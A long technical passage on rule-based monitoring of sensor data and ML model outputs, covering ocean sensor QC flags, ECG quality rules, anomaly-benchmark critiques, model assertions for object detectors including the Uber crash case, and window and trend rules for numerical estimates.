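Several tests use two limits, one to mark a reading as suspect and one to fail it. A reading fails if it is outside the range the sensor can physically produce, and is suspect if it is only outside a narrower range chosen by the operator. In the manual's example, a spike above 8 °C fails, and one between 3 and 8 °C is suspect because smaller spikes may be real.

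The seasonal, rate and neighbour tests can never produce a fail. The seasonal test has no fail flag because temperature and salinity vary so much in some places. A fail therefore means roughly that the reading can't be right, and a suspect flag means that someone should look at it. A monitor could automatically withhold failed readings from a model, but treating suspect readings the same way would be risky.

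Under the manual, local operators set the limits, which must not be arbitrary, and must publish them. Later tests never change earlier flags. In the example, the flat-line test fails at 10:00, but the 06:00 and 07:00 readings are still marked as passes, so anyone who trains a model on the stored data also has to check the readings before the first alarm.

Even a mature rule set can be ambiguous. According to the manual's text, a reading fails when the five most recent readings are equal, but the manual's code compares the newest reading with five earlier ones, so six readings must be equal. The harbour table follows the text. With the code, the fail flag would come an hour later.

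The tests also don't suit every instrument. In *Quality Control*, the Ocean Observatories Initiative praises QARTOD's documentation and its simple, easily interpreted results, but finds the tests a poor match for seismic and multispectral sensors. A seismometer working well produces sudden large changes.

### Quality rules for electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In 2011 the medical data project PhysioNet and the conference Computing in Cardiology held a competition for software that could judge an ECG's quality on a mobile phone. With such software, a health worker in a remote village could repeat a bad recording while the patient was still there. Silva, Moody and Celi report in *Improving the Quality of ECGs Collected Using Mobile Phones* that 49 teams and individuals took part.

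The data were 2,000 ECGs, each with 12 signals (called leads) lasting ten seconds. Twenty-three volunteers, ten of whom had never read an ECG, graded them from A to F. The organisers averaged the grades and labelled 1,733 recordings acceptable or unacceptable. They left out the other 267, nearly all of which had only one grade. The labels are based on people's opinions of the recordings, which, as with photographs, may differ from what makes a diagnostic model fail.

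Benjamin Moody, in *Rule-Based Methods for ECG Quality Control*, used almost nothing but flat-line and range rules. His program rejected a recording if at least two of its 12 signals were bad. On the 998 labelled training recordings, the rules gave these results:

| Rule | Bad recordings rejected (of 225) | Good recordings rejected (of 773) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant for 200 milliseconds or more | 123 | 0 |
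| Total range below 0.2 millivolts | 98 | 0 |
| Total range above 15 millivolts | 46 | 12 |
| Combined program | 147 | 9 |

The combined program also had a rule that accepted recordings. A healthy ECG is quiet between heartbeats, so Moody cut each signal into overlapping intervals of 64 milliseconds and called an interval quiet if it varied by less than 0.1 millivolts. If between 64% and 96% of the intervals were quiet in every signal, the program accepted the recording without checking its range. This kept three good recordings that the range rule would have rejected.

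Moody's program classified 91.3% of the training recordings and 89.6% of the test recordings correctly. Accepting every training recording would have scored 77.5%, so the training figure is less impressive than it looks. As a monitor, the program had 94% precision on these recordings (147 of 156 rejections were right) and 65% recall, so about a third of the bad recordings got through. Moody calls the competition's scoring somewhat unrealistic. Repeating a good recording wastes a minute or two, while sending a bad one to a distant cardiologist can have much worse consequences.

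A stricter program can therefore be more useful and still score lower. In *Computer Algorithms for Evaluating the Quality of ECGs in Real Time*, Xia, Garcia and colleagues describe a chain of tests for flat signals, missing signals, signals that run off the chart, uneven variation over time, and poor correlation between leads. A recording had to pass every test. On the training data, the chain caught 95% of the bad recordings, compared with Moody's 65%, but it also rejected 17% of the good ones, and its accuracy was 85.9%. The weakest test was the one for poor correlation between leads, which on its own caught 40% of bad recordings and rejected 12% of good ones, even though Xia and colleagues had first set aside recordings with flat or missing signals.

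The same team won the main event. Its second method combines the test results for single leads and pairs of leads in a 12 × 12 matrix and computes one score from it. Xia and colleagues report 90.0% accuracy for this method on test data, while Silva and colleagues list the team's best result as 93.2%. A learned classifier came second with 92.6%. Hayn, Jammerbund and Schreier came fourth with 91.6%. *ECG Quality Assessment for Patient Empowerment in mHealth Applications* describes their method, which uses thresholds on amplitude, slope and repeated values together with a heartbeat detector. One rule counts how often the leads would cross if plotted one below another, since a drifting signal can make neighbouring leads unreadable.

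The best programs had little room to improve, because they already matched the labels about as well as the volunteers who had produced them. A single volunteer's grade agreed with the final label about 92% of the time. Chudáček, Zach and colleagues, in *Simple Scoring System for ECG Quality Assessment on Android Platform*, show pairs of recordings with similar faults but opposite labels, so no rule that responds to the fault can get both right.

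Chudáček and colleagues also argue that simple rules generalize better to new data. Their five if-then rules scored 0.833 on the main test set, well behind the leaders, but 0.872 on a hidden set, just behind the winner's 0.873. They suspect the more sophisticated entries had overfitted the published data.

But the hidden-set score also rewarded speed. It was accuracy × e^(−(t − 0.5)/10), where t is the running time in seconds. A program that takes almost no time gains 5%, which turns an accuracy of 0.83 into a score of 0.872. One that takes 3.7 seconds, the time Xia and colleagues report for their correlation test between leads, loses 27%. Hayn and colleagues won this event with a 64-line version of their rules, which had an accuracy of 0.834 on the main test set. Speed could account for the whole improvement in both cases.

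Later work kept using simple thresholds. Langley, Di Marco and colleagues had entered the competition with rules for flat baselines, saturation, drift, steep slopes, and amplitudes that were too low or too high. Researchers from the same group then built a version that measures each kind of contamination separately in every lead and compares it with one limit. *Evaluation of an algorithm based on single-condition decision rules* trained these limits on the competition data and compared them with a learned classifier. Limits fitted this way are still easy to read, but inconsistent labels affect them just as they affect a classifier.

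### One-line rules on anomaly benchmarks

Researchers usually compare anomaly detectors for time series on public datasets with labeled anomalies. Wu and Keogh tested how many of these problems they could solve with a single line of MATLAB code that used only basic operations such as mean, maximum and difference. In a Yahoo collection of 367 series, one-liners solved 316, or 86.1%. They did less well on the 67 series of real data, solving 44.

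Most of these one-liners are rate-of-change rules. They mark a point if the difference from the previous reading exceeds

c · (moving standard deviation of the differences) + b,

in some cases with the moving average of the differences added. For 193 of the series, a fixed number b was enough. In a NASA collection, some anomalies are signals that suddenly freeze, and a flat-line rule over three readings finds them.

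The 86% is an upper bound on what one-line rules could achieve. Wu and Keogh searched for c, b and the length of the moving window separately for each series, while they could see the marked anomalies. An engineer who sets limits for next month's data has no such marks, so these results do not show that the rules would find 86% of faults in use.

It is stronger evidence about the benchmarks. If one line of code can separate the anomalies, a high score on the same data can't show that a neural network was needed. The labels were also unreliable. One NASA series contains three nearly identical frozen stretches, but only one is marked as an anomaly, so a rule that correctly flagged all three would be scored as raising two false alarms. In many Yahoo series, the last anomaly comes near the end, so a program that always marked the final point would do well. Wu and Keogh also object to series in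 which anomalies fill a third or more of the data, because real faults are rare.

They published a replacement, the UCR archive, with one anomaly in each series. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) lists results on it. DAMP, which looks for the stretch least like anything earlier in the series, scores 55.6, and older neural networks such as USAD and TranAD score between 19.0 and 27.6. The best published method listed scores 72.8.

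In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu and Paparrizos call a single anomaly per series unrealistic. They assembled TSB-AD, which contains 1,070 checked series from 40 collections, and ran 40 detectors on it. Their preferred score, VUS-PR, combines precision and recall over all possible alarm limits and tolerates small errors in timing. On series from a single sensor, a version of principal component analysis, a century-old statistical method, scored best. It learns the usual shapes of short stretches and measures how badly a new stretch fits them. More than half of the top 12 detectors were statistical. Neural networks did better on data from several sensors. In *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues also urge researchers to test complex detectors against simple baselines.

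By 2026 learned detectors had moved ahead on TSB-AD. On 350 single-sensor series, *LEAP* (2026) reports average VUS-PR scores of 0.58 for PaAno, a learned method with extra processing of its output, and 0.54 for TSPulse, a pretrained model. LEAP's own neural network scored 0.04 higher than PaAno. For series with several sensors, *Surprised by Attention* (2026) reports 0.493 for its own learned detector and lower scores for classical methods.

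Berghaus (2026), in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, gave a language model a simple detector and let it rewrite the code about 100 times in an hour, scoring each version on artificial anomalies. The best results were short, readable programs without a neural network, and they scored higher than deep and pretrained detectors on a selection of TSB-AD data. The comparison did not include LEAP or PaAno. The program for single sensors describes each stretch of data with 19 numbers, one of which reacts when part of the stretch goes quiet or freezes, much as a flat-line rule does.

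Principal component analysis and Berghaus's programs both learn what is normal from each series, and none of these winners is a hand-written rule with a fixed limit. The corrected benchmarks are therefore better evidence for simple statistics than for a rule such as "alarm above 18 °C". They also provide little evidence about cases where the engineer knows something that isn't in the data, such as the instrument's span.

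Rules that compare sensors are especially hard to assess on public data. *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (Pinet, Cumin and colleagues, 2026) checked 373 longer anomalies in eight collections to see whether any single sensor moved more than three standard deviations from its recent average, and whether the correlations between sensors changed. None of the anomalies showed up only in the correlations.

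The single-sensor check is easy to pass by luck. In one collection, the shortest of these anomalies spans 38 sensors and ten time steps, and independent, normally distributed readings of that size would pass about 64% of the time. But luck does not explain the results on six of the eight collections, where at least half of the anomalies exceeded the limit on 89% or more of their time steps. The check also starts from the marked anomalies, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Pinet and colleagues built artificial data in which only the relation between sensors broke, and detectors that treated each sensor separately did no better than chance on it. A neighbour rule may be valuable in a plant with such faults, but the eight collections can't show whether it is.

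### Real events that break the same rules

A rule that uses only a sensor's readings can't distinguish a fault from a rare event that produces the same readings. If a storm mixes cold deep water into the harbour and the temperature falls by 4 °C in an hour, the rate rule raises an alarm just as it would for a loose cable. This is why QARTOD's flag 3 covers both "suspect" and "of high interest".

Even people who study the data afterwards can confuse the two. A well-known series of taxi demand in New York has five marked anomalies, including a blizzard and the city's marathon. Wu and Keogh found that the marathon anomaly came from the clock change to winter time on the same day. They also found at least seven unmarked events that equally deserved a mark, including public holidays and street protests. If a detector had flagged the protests, its alarms would have been counted as false.

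An ECG may be recorded to catch a rare event, and a quality rule may reject the recording because of that event. Hayn and colleagues' quality score falls when the heartbeat appears irregular, because noise can cause errors in heartbeat detection. An arrhythmia also makes the heartbeat irregular, so the rule may reject a clean recording from a patient who needs treatment. Silva and colleagues describe a similar problem in detecting swapped electrodes. An enlarged right side of the heart can produce the same unusual pattern when every electrode is in the right place.

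Flat-line rules are less prone to this confusion. Moody observes that a real ECG always contains some noise, so an exactly constant signal suggests an equipment fault. For most other rules, an engineer needs evidence from a second source. The UCR archive includes a pulse signal with one slightly odd beat, and Wu and Keogh knew the beat was real because an ECG recorded at the same time showed an abnormal heartbeat. IOOS suggests that an operator may accept a rapid change in temperature if salinity or another quantity also changes rapidly. In the harbour, a storm would cool both sensors, so the rate rule would trigger on each but the neighbour rule would not trigger. A fault in a shared power supply could produce the same pattern, and a wind gauge on a separate supply would help to distinguish the fault from a storm.

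What should happen to a flagged reading depends on what caused the alarm. A faulty reading should not reach the model, but a real storm reading should, because the model would otherwise forecast calm water. Even with that reading, the forecast may be poor if the training data contained few storms. Automatic rules often can't distinguish faults from real events. CMAR's *QC Overview*, from a Canadian coastal monitoring programme, states where possible whether a flagged reading is more likely to be suspect or of interest. Experts then review the automatic flags and add others by hand.

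## Rules on the consistency of classifications and detections

A monitor can check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. If a car vanishes from an object detector's output for one frame and then returns, at least one output is wrong. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) turned such rules into a general method. The term "assertion" comes from programming, where it means a line of code that tests a condition the programmer expects to hold.

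A model assertion is a hand-written function that takes recent inputs and outputs from one or more models and returns a severity score. Some assertions return only 0 or 1, and others return a count, such as the number of objects that flickered. A score of 0 is an abstention, so it doesn't mean that the output is right. An assertion needs no access to the model's internals, and it can also check labels made by people.

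Kang and colleagues use severity scores only to rank cases. Their software selects flagged frames for people to label, favouring those that rank high on a rule's score. The scores therefore don't need to be calibrated so that, for example, 0.8 means an 80% chance of an error. To set a threshold for a rule that triggers braking, however, an engineer has to find out how often a given score goes with a real error.

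### Overlapping, flickering and short-lived boxes

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a class and a confidence score. Sometimes it draws several boxes around one car. The simplest rule for detecting this error raises an alarm if three vehicle boxes overlap heavily. Two overlapping boxes would be a poor criterion, since one car often partly hides another.

*Data Management for ML-based Analytics and Beyond*, by Kang, Guibas and colleagues, gives code for this rule. The code goes through every ordered triple of different boxes and adds 1 to the score if each box overlaps the other two. Three boxes can be ordered in six ways, so a cluster of three scores 6 and a cluster of four scores 24. Counting each set of three boxes six times does not affect a ranking. The code counts any overlap, however slight, so a queue of cars seen from a low camera could trigger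 the rule. A practical version would need a minimum overlap. The rule also suits vehicles better than people or animals, whose boxes can overlap heavily even when every detection is correct.

The flicker rule needs three frames. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a box in frame t and a box in frame t + 2 have an IoU of at least 0.5, there should be a box between them in frame t + 1. Suppose a traffic camera delivers 30 frames a second and the detector returns these boxes for one car:

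| Frame | Left and right edges (pixels) | Top and bottom edges (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 180 | 50 and 90 |
| 2 | no box | no box |
| 3 | 110 and 190 | 50 and 90 |

Each box covers 80 × 40 = 3,200 pixels. They share 70 × 40 = 2,800 pixels and together cover 3,200 + 3,200 − 2,800 = 3,600, so the IoU is 2,800 / 3,600 ≈ 0.78. Frame 2 should therefore contain a box, and the monitor raises an alarm, but only after frame 3 arrives, a thirtieth of a second after the gap.

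The alarm doesn't show which frame is wrong. The detector may have missed a real car in frame 2, or it may have mistaken a reflection in a shop window for a car in the other frames.

The rule also depends on the frame rate. For two boxes 80 pixels wide, the IoU drops below 0.5 once the car has moved about 27 pixels between the first frame and the third. This car moves 10 pixels in that time. At 10 frames a second it would move 30 pixels, the IoU would be 0.45, and the rule would miss the flicker. At 2 frames a second the boxes would not overlap. For this reason, Kang and colleagues did not use the flicker rule on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes sampled twice a second. The three-frame rule also misses gaps of two frames, whatever the frame rate.

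Flicker often occurs because a visible object's confidence briefly drops below the detector's cut-off. *Albireo* (2026) explains that partial occlusion, blur, or a change in light or size can cause this drop. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, successive confidences of 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53 would make the detection of a car disappear and then return.

A related rule flags objects that appear too briefly. A box in frame t should overlap a box in frame t − 1 or frame t + 1, and a box that overlaps neither is probably a false detection. Other rules need only one frame or a speed estimate. In their later paper, Kang and colleagues suggest flagging any car that seems to be more than 10 metres above the ground or moving faster than 120 miles an hour.

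### Disagreement between camera and lidar

Many automated vehicles carry both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Kang and colleagues heard from contacts at a vehicle company that the models for the two sensors sometimes disagree. Their rule projects the lidar model's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and checks whether they match the camera model's boxes. If they don't match, at least one model is wrong.

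The short example function for the rule counts lidar boxes that overlap no camera box. It doesn't count camera boxes that overlap no lidar box, so an object that only the camera model found would score 0. A developer who wants to detect both kinds of disagreement has to run the comparison in both directions.

The value of such a rule depends on how often the two models miss the same object. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes and checked which found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The first four columns of figures are their results. The last two, calculated from those results, show the share of one detector's misses that the other could reveal.

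| Distance | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Camera misses that lidar reveals | Lidar misses that camera reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 72% | 67% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 54% | 36% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 43% | 18% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 24% | 6% |
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 42% | 22% |

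The last two columns show roughly the best recall that a disagreement rule could reach with these detectors. Close to the car, the rule could reveal about two-thirds of the misses. Beyond 50 metres it could reveal few, because each detector misses most of the objects that the other misses. The figures somewhat overstate the misses, since Cao and colleagues also counted a badly placed box as a miss. The figures cover only real objects, so they can't be used to calculate the rule's precision.

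The rule would probably raise many alarms. The scenes contain about 31 labelled objects per frame, and the detectors disagree on 31% of them, or nearly ten per frame. A car that braked at every disagreement would brake too often to be practical. An engineer might apply the rule only to nearby objects in the car's lane, where a miss matters most and the two detectors agree more often.

A disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own motion. If the camera's data differ more from the prediction than the radar's do, the camera is more likely to be wrong. This check is an optional extension to the paper's main method. It fails if both sensors have been wrong for a while, because the prediction is then based on bad data.

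*RACF* (2026) describes a car that compares a distance estimated from its camera with one from its lidar. If the two differ by less than a lower limit, the system keeps the camera's estimate. Above that limit, it gives increasing weight to a repaired estimate, which fully replaces the original at an upper limit. For example, with limits of 0.5 and 1.5 metres and a linear increase, a difference of 1 metre gives the original and repaired estimates equal weight. The system uses the lidar only to trigger the repair, because lidar readings were too hard to convert reliably into the camera's distances to serve as a replacement.

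### A heart-rhythm diagnosis that changes back

Consistency rules also work on classifications of a time series. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that neural networks can recognise in an ECG. Medical researchers told Kang and colleagues that a network's diagnosis can switch back and forth rapidly. European cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses the condition. Kang and colleagues' rule therefore raises an alarm if the network's answer goes from class A to class B and back to A within 30 seconds.

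Suppose the network outputs "normal" until second 20, "atrial fibrillation" until second 32, and "normal" after that. The monitor raises an alarm because the two changes are 12 seconds apart. It would raise no alarm if the middle diagnosis lasted 40 seconds, or if the recording ended at second 30, before the diagnosis changed back.

Unlike the signal-quality rules for ECGs, this rule checks the diagnosis, so it may trigger on a clean recording. If a patient's heart really fibrillated for 12 seconds, the network was right about the rhythm, but the episode was too short for a diagnosis under the guidelines. The rule only works on models that output named classes. A pressure forecast that swings between 6.1 and 6.4 bar needs rules on numerical outputs.

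### Identifiers, attributes and automatic corrections

The flicker, brief-appearance and ECG rules have the same form, in which something changes and changes back too soon. Kang and colleagues saved developers from writing each one separately by adding what they call consistency assertions to their software library. The developer supplies three things:

- an identifier for each output, which says what person or object it belongs to
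- attributes that must match whenever the identifier is the same
- a minimum duration, T

The software then generates the rules, allowing an identifier at most one appearance or disappearance within any T seconds. If T is one second, a car may drive into view and stay, but the software raises an alarm if the car appears, vanishes 0.3 seconds later and then returns.

One example comes from a laboratory that studies bias in television news. Its models find faces and assign each one a name, a gender and a hair colour. The name can serve as the identifier, with gender and hair colour as attributes. If the models identify the same presenter 20 times and label the hair brown 18 times and blond twice, the rule flags the mismatch.

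The software also proposes a correction. For an attribute, it suggests the most common value, so the two blond entries become brown. For a violation of the minimum duration, it may remove, change or add an output. To add one, it needs another function from the developer that determines where the missing box belongs. In the flicker example, averaging the boxes in frames 1 and 3 puts the missing box between pixels 105 and 185.

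Majority voting can replace correct labels with wrong ones. If a detector labels a truck "car" in six frames and "truck" in four, the correction changes the four correct labels to "car". If it labels the truck "car" in all ten frames, the rule misses the error because the labels are consistent.

Filling gaps in detections for too long can reduce accuracy. *Albireo*, a system that finds objects in video on small devices, keeps a recent high-confidence detection when the detector misses the object, for at most two consecutive frames on which the detector runs. In pilot tests, allowing 5 or 8 frames reduced accuracy because boxes stayed on the screen after they no longer matched an object.

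Checking whether an object's class stays the same across frames depends on the object's identifier. Cars in traffic footage rarely have readable number plates, so the software gives each new box a new identifier and keeps it while the box persists across frames. If two cars pass each other and swap identifiers, a class may seem to change even though the detector classified both cars correctly. The rule also misses a class change if the software gives the object a new identifier at the same time.

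### Changing classifications in the 2018 Uber crash

An automated test car operated by Uber made that second mistake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists how the car's software classified her:

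| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
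| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. A few consecutive positions would have shown her crossing the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object that seemed to be standing still or following the lane.

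Kang and colleagues mention the crash as an example of what such errors can lead to. A rule against an object's class changing from A to B and back to A would have triggered 4.2 seconds before impact, when the class changed from "other" back to "vehicle". The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact, so the alarm would have come early enough. But the monitor would have had to recognise the object by its position, because the car's software treated a reclassified object as new. A monitor that relied on the same tracking would have found several short-lived objects and no change of class.

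For an alarm to prevent the crash, the software or the operator would also have had to respond to it. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. The crash is therefore weak evidence that a consistency rule would have saved the woman's life.

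To address the problem, Uber changed the tracking software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. Uber also made the software account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

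### Precision without recall

Kang and colleagues tested six rules in four areas: television news, traffic video, automated driving and ECG classification. They wanted to know whether such rules are easy to write and whether their alarms are correct. For each rule they drew 50 alarms at random and checked by hand whether the model had made a mistake.

| Rule | Lines of code, with helper functions | Alarms with a model error | Alarms with a model or identifier error |
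|---|---|---|---|
| News presenter's attributes match | 39 | 100% | 100% |
| ECG diagnosis doesn't change back within 30 seconds | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Object doesn't flicker | 60 | 96% | 100% |
| Object doesn't appear too briefly | 35 | 88% | 100% |
| Three vehicles don't overlap heavily | 28 | 100% | – |
| Lidar and camera agree | 28 | 98% | – |

Each rule took at most 60 lines, and precision on the models' outputs was between 88% and 100%. The third column shows where the false alarms came from. In 6 of the 50 brief-appearance alarms, the detector's output was correct and the error came from the function that assigns identifiers.

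Fifty alarms give only a rough estimate of precision. If 44 of the 50 are correct, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 95%. Even if all 50 are correct, the result is compatible with a true precision of 93%.

The test conditions also favoured the rules. The laboratory supplied 50 hours of news that it already knew was problematic. The traffic detector had been trained on still photographs and made many mistakes on video. With a better detector, real errors would be rarer, and the rules' precision would fall if false alarms stayed as common.

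Kang and colleagues did not measure recall on the models' outputs. To do so, they would have had to count every mistake in a sample of frames, including frames without an alarm. A rule that caught one mistake in a thousand could have scored 100% in their test. High precision makes the rules useful for finding examples of errors, but it doesn't show that output without alarms is safe.

In a test on human labels, the labelling company Scale AI labelled vehicles in 1,000 random frames of the traffic video. It returned 469 boxes, and 32 had the wrong class. A rule that tracked each object and required its label to stay the same caught 4 of the 32, or 12.5%. The rule can catch a wrong label only if the same object has a different label in another frame, so it missed errors on objects that were labelled only once or given the same wrong label every time. People make different mistakes from a detector,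 so the rule may catch a different share of a detector's errors.

The rules found errors that a check on confidence would have missed. For each of the three rules on traffic video, Kang and colleagues took the ten errors with the highest confidence. Some were at the 94th percentile, so the detector was more confident in them than in about 94% of its boxes. In flicker errors, the missing box has no confidence of its own, so they used the average confidence of the boxes around the gap.

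In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to use a lidar detector's confidence to predict whether it had missed a road user ahead of the car. The AUROC was 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suspect that frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and that a crowded frame is more likely to contain at least one object detected with high confidence.

### Retraining on corrected labels

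Corrections can also serve as training data. Kang and colleagues retrained the traffic detector on 1,000 frames labelled by the software rather than by hand. The flicker rule had triggered in 750 of these frames, and the other 250 were chosen at random.

They measured the result in mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object detectors. To compute the average precision for one class, an evaluator accepts the detector's boxes one at a time, from most to least confident. A box is correct if it overlaps a real object of that class closely enough. After each box, the evaluator notes the share of accepted boxes that are correct and the share of real objects found so far. The average precision is the area under the curve of the first share plotted against the second, and the mAP is the mean over all classes. A detector scores 100 if it finds every object and ranks no false box above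 a correct one.

Retraining raised the traffic detector's mAP from 34.4 to 49.9. The camera detector for automated driving, which was trained on boxes filled in from the lidar model, improved from 10.6 to 14.1, and the ECG classifier's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 72.1%. The gain on traffic video is large, but the comparison was only with the detector before retraining, so some of the gain may have come from extra training on footage from that one camera. Retraining on 1,000 frames with uncorrected labels would have shown how much the corrections added.

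### Rule languages and learned rules

Kang and colleagues noted two weaknesses of their method: some rules about time are awkward to write as ordinary code, and they had not tested the rules thoroughly in real-time systems. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, addressed both with a monitor that reads rules written in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "previous" and "until". In words, their flicker rule reads:

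If an object in the current frame has a confidence above 0.8 and is away from the edges of the image, then the previous frame contains an object with the same identifier and a confidence above 0.7.

The condition about edges prevents false alarms when objects enter the picture normally. The rule compares each frame only with earlier ones, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for another frame. But when a car vanishes for one frame, the alarm comes only when it returns, because the rule checks only objects that are present. A child who steps out from behind a parked van would also trigger the rule, even though the detector is right and the car should brake. A second rule requires at least 30% of the area of an object's box to overlap its previous box.

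In a driving simulator with ten objects in view, checking either rule took less than a millisecond, but checking the flicker rule took almost 40 times as long with ten objects as with five. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only speed, not how many alarms were correct.

Later rule languages extend the idea. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) lets rules describe the relative positions of objects in more detail, but some of its rules assume that the tracker gives every object a unique identifier in all frames, an assumption that failed in Tempe. RTLola, described in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025), evaluates rules on live streams of sensor data. Engineers have used it on unmanned aircraft, and the tutorial builds a monitor for a drone that watches other flying objects in its path.

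*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses rules about distances between embeddings rather than about named objects. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from a camera image. For example, a rule might require a robot's view to eventually come close to one of several example pictures of its goal. Such rules can cover scenes that are hard to describe, but the distance limits are hard to set because a value like 0.3 has little meaning to a person.

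Some consistency errors are too subtle for a fixed rule. A truck's boxes may overlap from frame to frame, as they should, but change size in a way that is impossible for a real truck. Kang and colleagues developed Fixy for such cases. The developer chooses quantities such as an object's volume, its speed and how long it stays in view, and Fixy learns from existing labels which values are normal. It then ranks the objects with the least likely values so that a person can inspect them. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) describes software that learns error-detection rules for each model and each class from the model's own training data, without domain knowledge from a person.

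Few companies appear to write rules about their models' outputs. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Teams in only two groups, one from a bank and one from an e-commerce company, had written assertions about their models' predictions. One of these teams knew that about 5% of cases should be positive and treated a jump to 20% as a sign of a problem with the model or the population.

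Five of the seven groups had left some or all of their knowledge of what a correct output looks like unwritten. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one practitioner told Leest and colleagues. Two teams wanted to write down how a model should behave in particular scenarios, but found it hard to get that knowledge from the people who had it and to decide which of the many possible scenarios deserved a rule. The sample is small and includes no driving or medical companies, where such rules may be more common.

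## Window and trend rules for numerical outputs

Some models output a number at every step, such as a pressure, the distance to an obstacle or the hours of life left in a bearing. Unlike a class label, this number nearly always changes a little between steps, so the rules restrict how large it may be, how often it may reverse direction, or how soon it may reach a limit.

Kaakai and Raffi group such rules by time scale. Their example is a model that estimates a quantity that grows linearly, with one limit above the line and another below. Present-time monitoring raises an alarm when the current output is outside the limits. Near-past monitoring searches a window of recent outputs for unexpected oscillation. Near-future monitoring extrapolates the trend and warns if the output is about to cross a limit.

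In their 2023 paper, they tested only present-time rules, on the weld photographs, and promised results for the other two time scales in later papers. In March 2026, dblp's list of Fateh Kaakai's publications showed nothing after 2023.

### Three rules on one series

Kaakai and Raffi describe the past and future rules without formulas, but simple ones will do. Let yₖ be the model's output at time tₖ. The monitor raises an alarm in any of these cases:

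- Bound: yₖ < L or yₖ > U
- Oscillation: the last n outputs contain at least m reversals. A reversal is a rise of more than δ followed directly by a fall of more than δ, or the other way round.
- Trend: b > 0 and t* − tₖ ≤ H, where b is the slope of a straight line fitted to the last n outputs, t* is the time at which that line reaches U, and H is the warning time the engineer wants.

With t̄ and ȳ as the mean time and mean output in the window, the usual least-squares fit gives:

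b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

t* = t̄ + (U − ȳ) / b

Suppose a tank has no pressure gauge, and a model estimates its pressure once a minute from other sensors. The upper limit U is 10 bar. Both window rules use the last five estimates, with m = 3, δ = 0.5 bar and H = 4 minutes.

| Minute | Estimate (bar) | Reversals in window | Predicted minutes to limit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | – | – | |
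| 2 | 6.8 | – | – | |
| 3 | 6.1 | – | – | |
| 4 | 6.9 | – | – | |
| 5 | 6.2 | 3 | 50 | Oscillation |
| 6 | 6.8 | 3 | 342 | Oscillation |
| 7 | 7.4 | 2 | 11.3 | |
| 8 | 8.1 | 1 | 6.1 | |
| 9 | 8.9 | 0 | 1.8 | Trend |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.7 | Trend |
| 11 | 10.2 | 0 | Already crossed | Bound, trend |

At minute 9, the window holds the estimates 6.2, 6.8, 7.4, 8.1 and 8.9 bar. The mean time is 7 minutes and the mean estimate is 7.48 bar. The slope is 6.7 / 10 = 0.67 bar per minute, so t* = 7 + 2.52 / 0.67 = 10.76 minutes. The trend rule warns two minutes before the bound rule.

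The oscillation alarm goes off even earlier, but it doesn't indicate that the pressure will rise, and the oscillation might be unrelated to the later rise.

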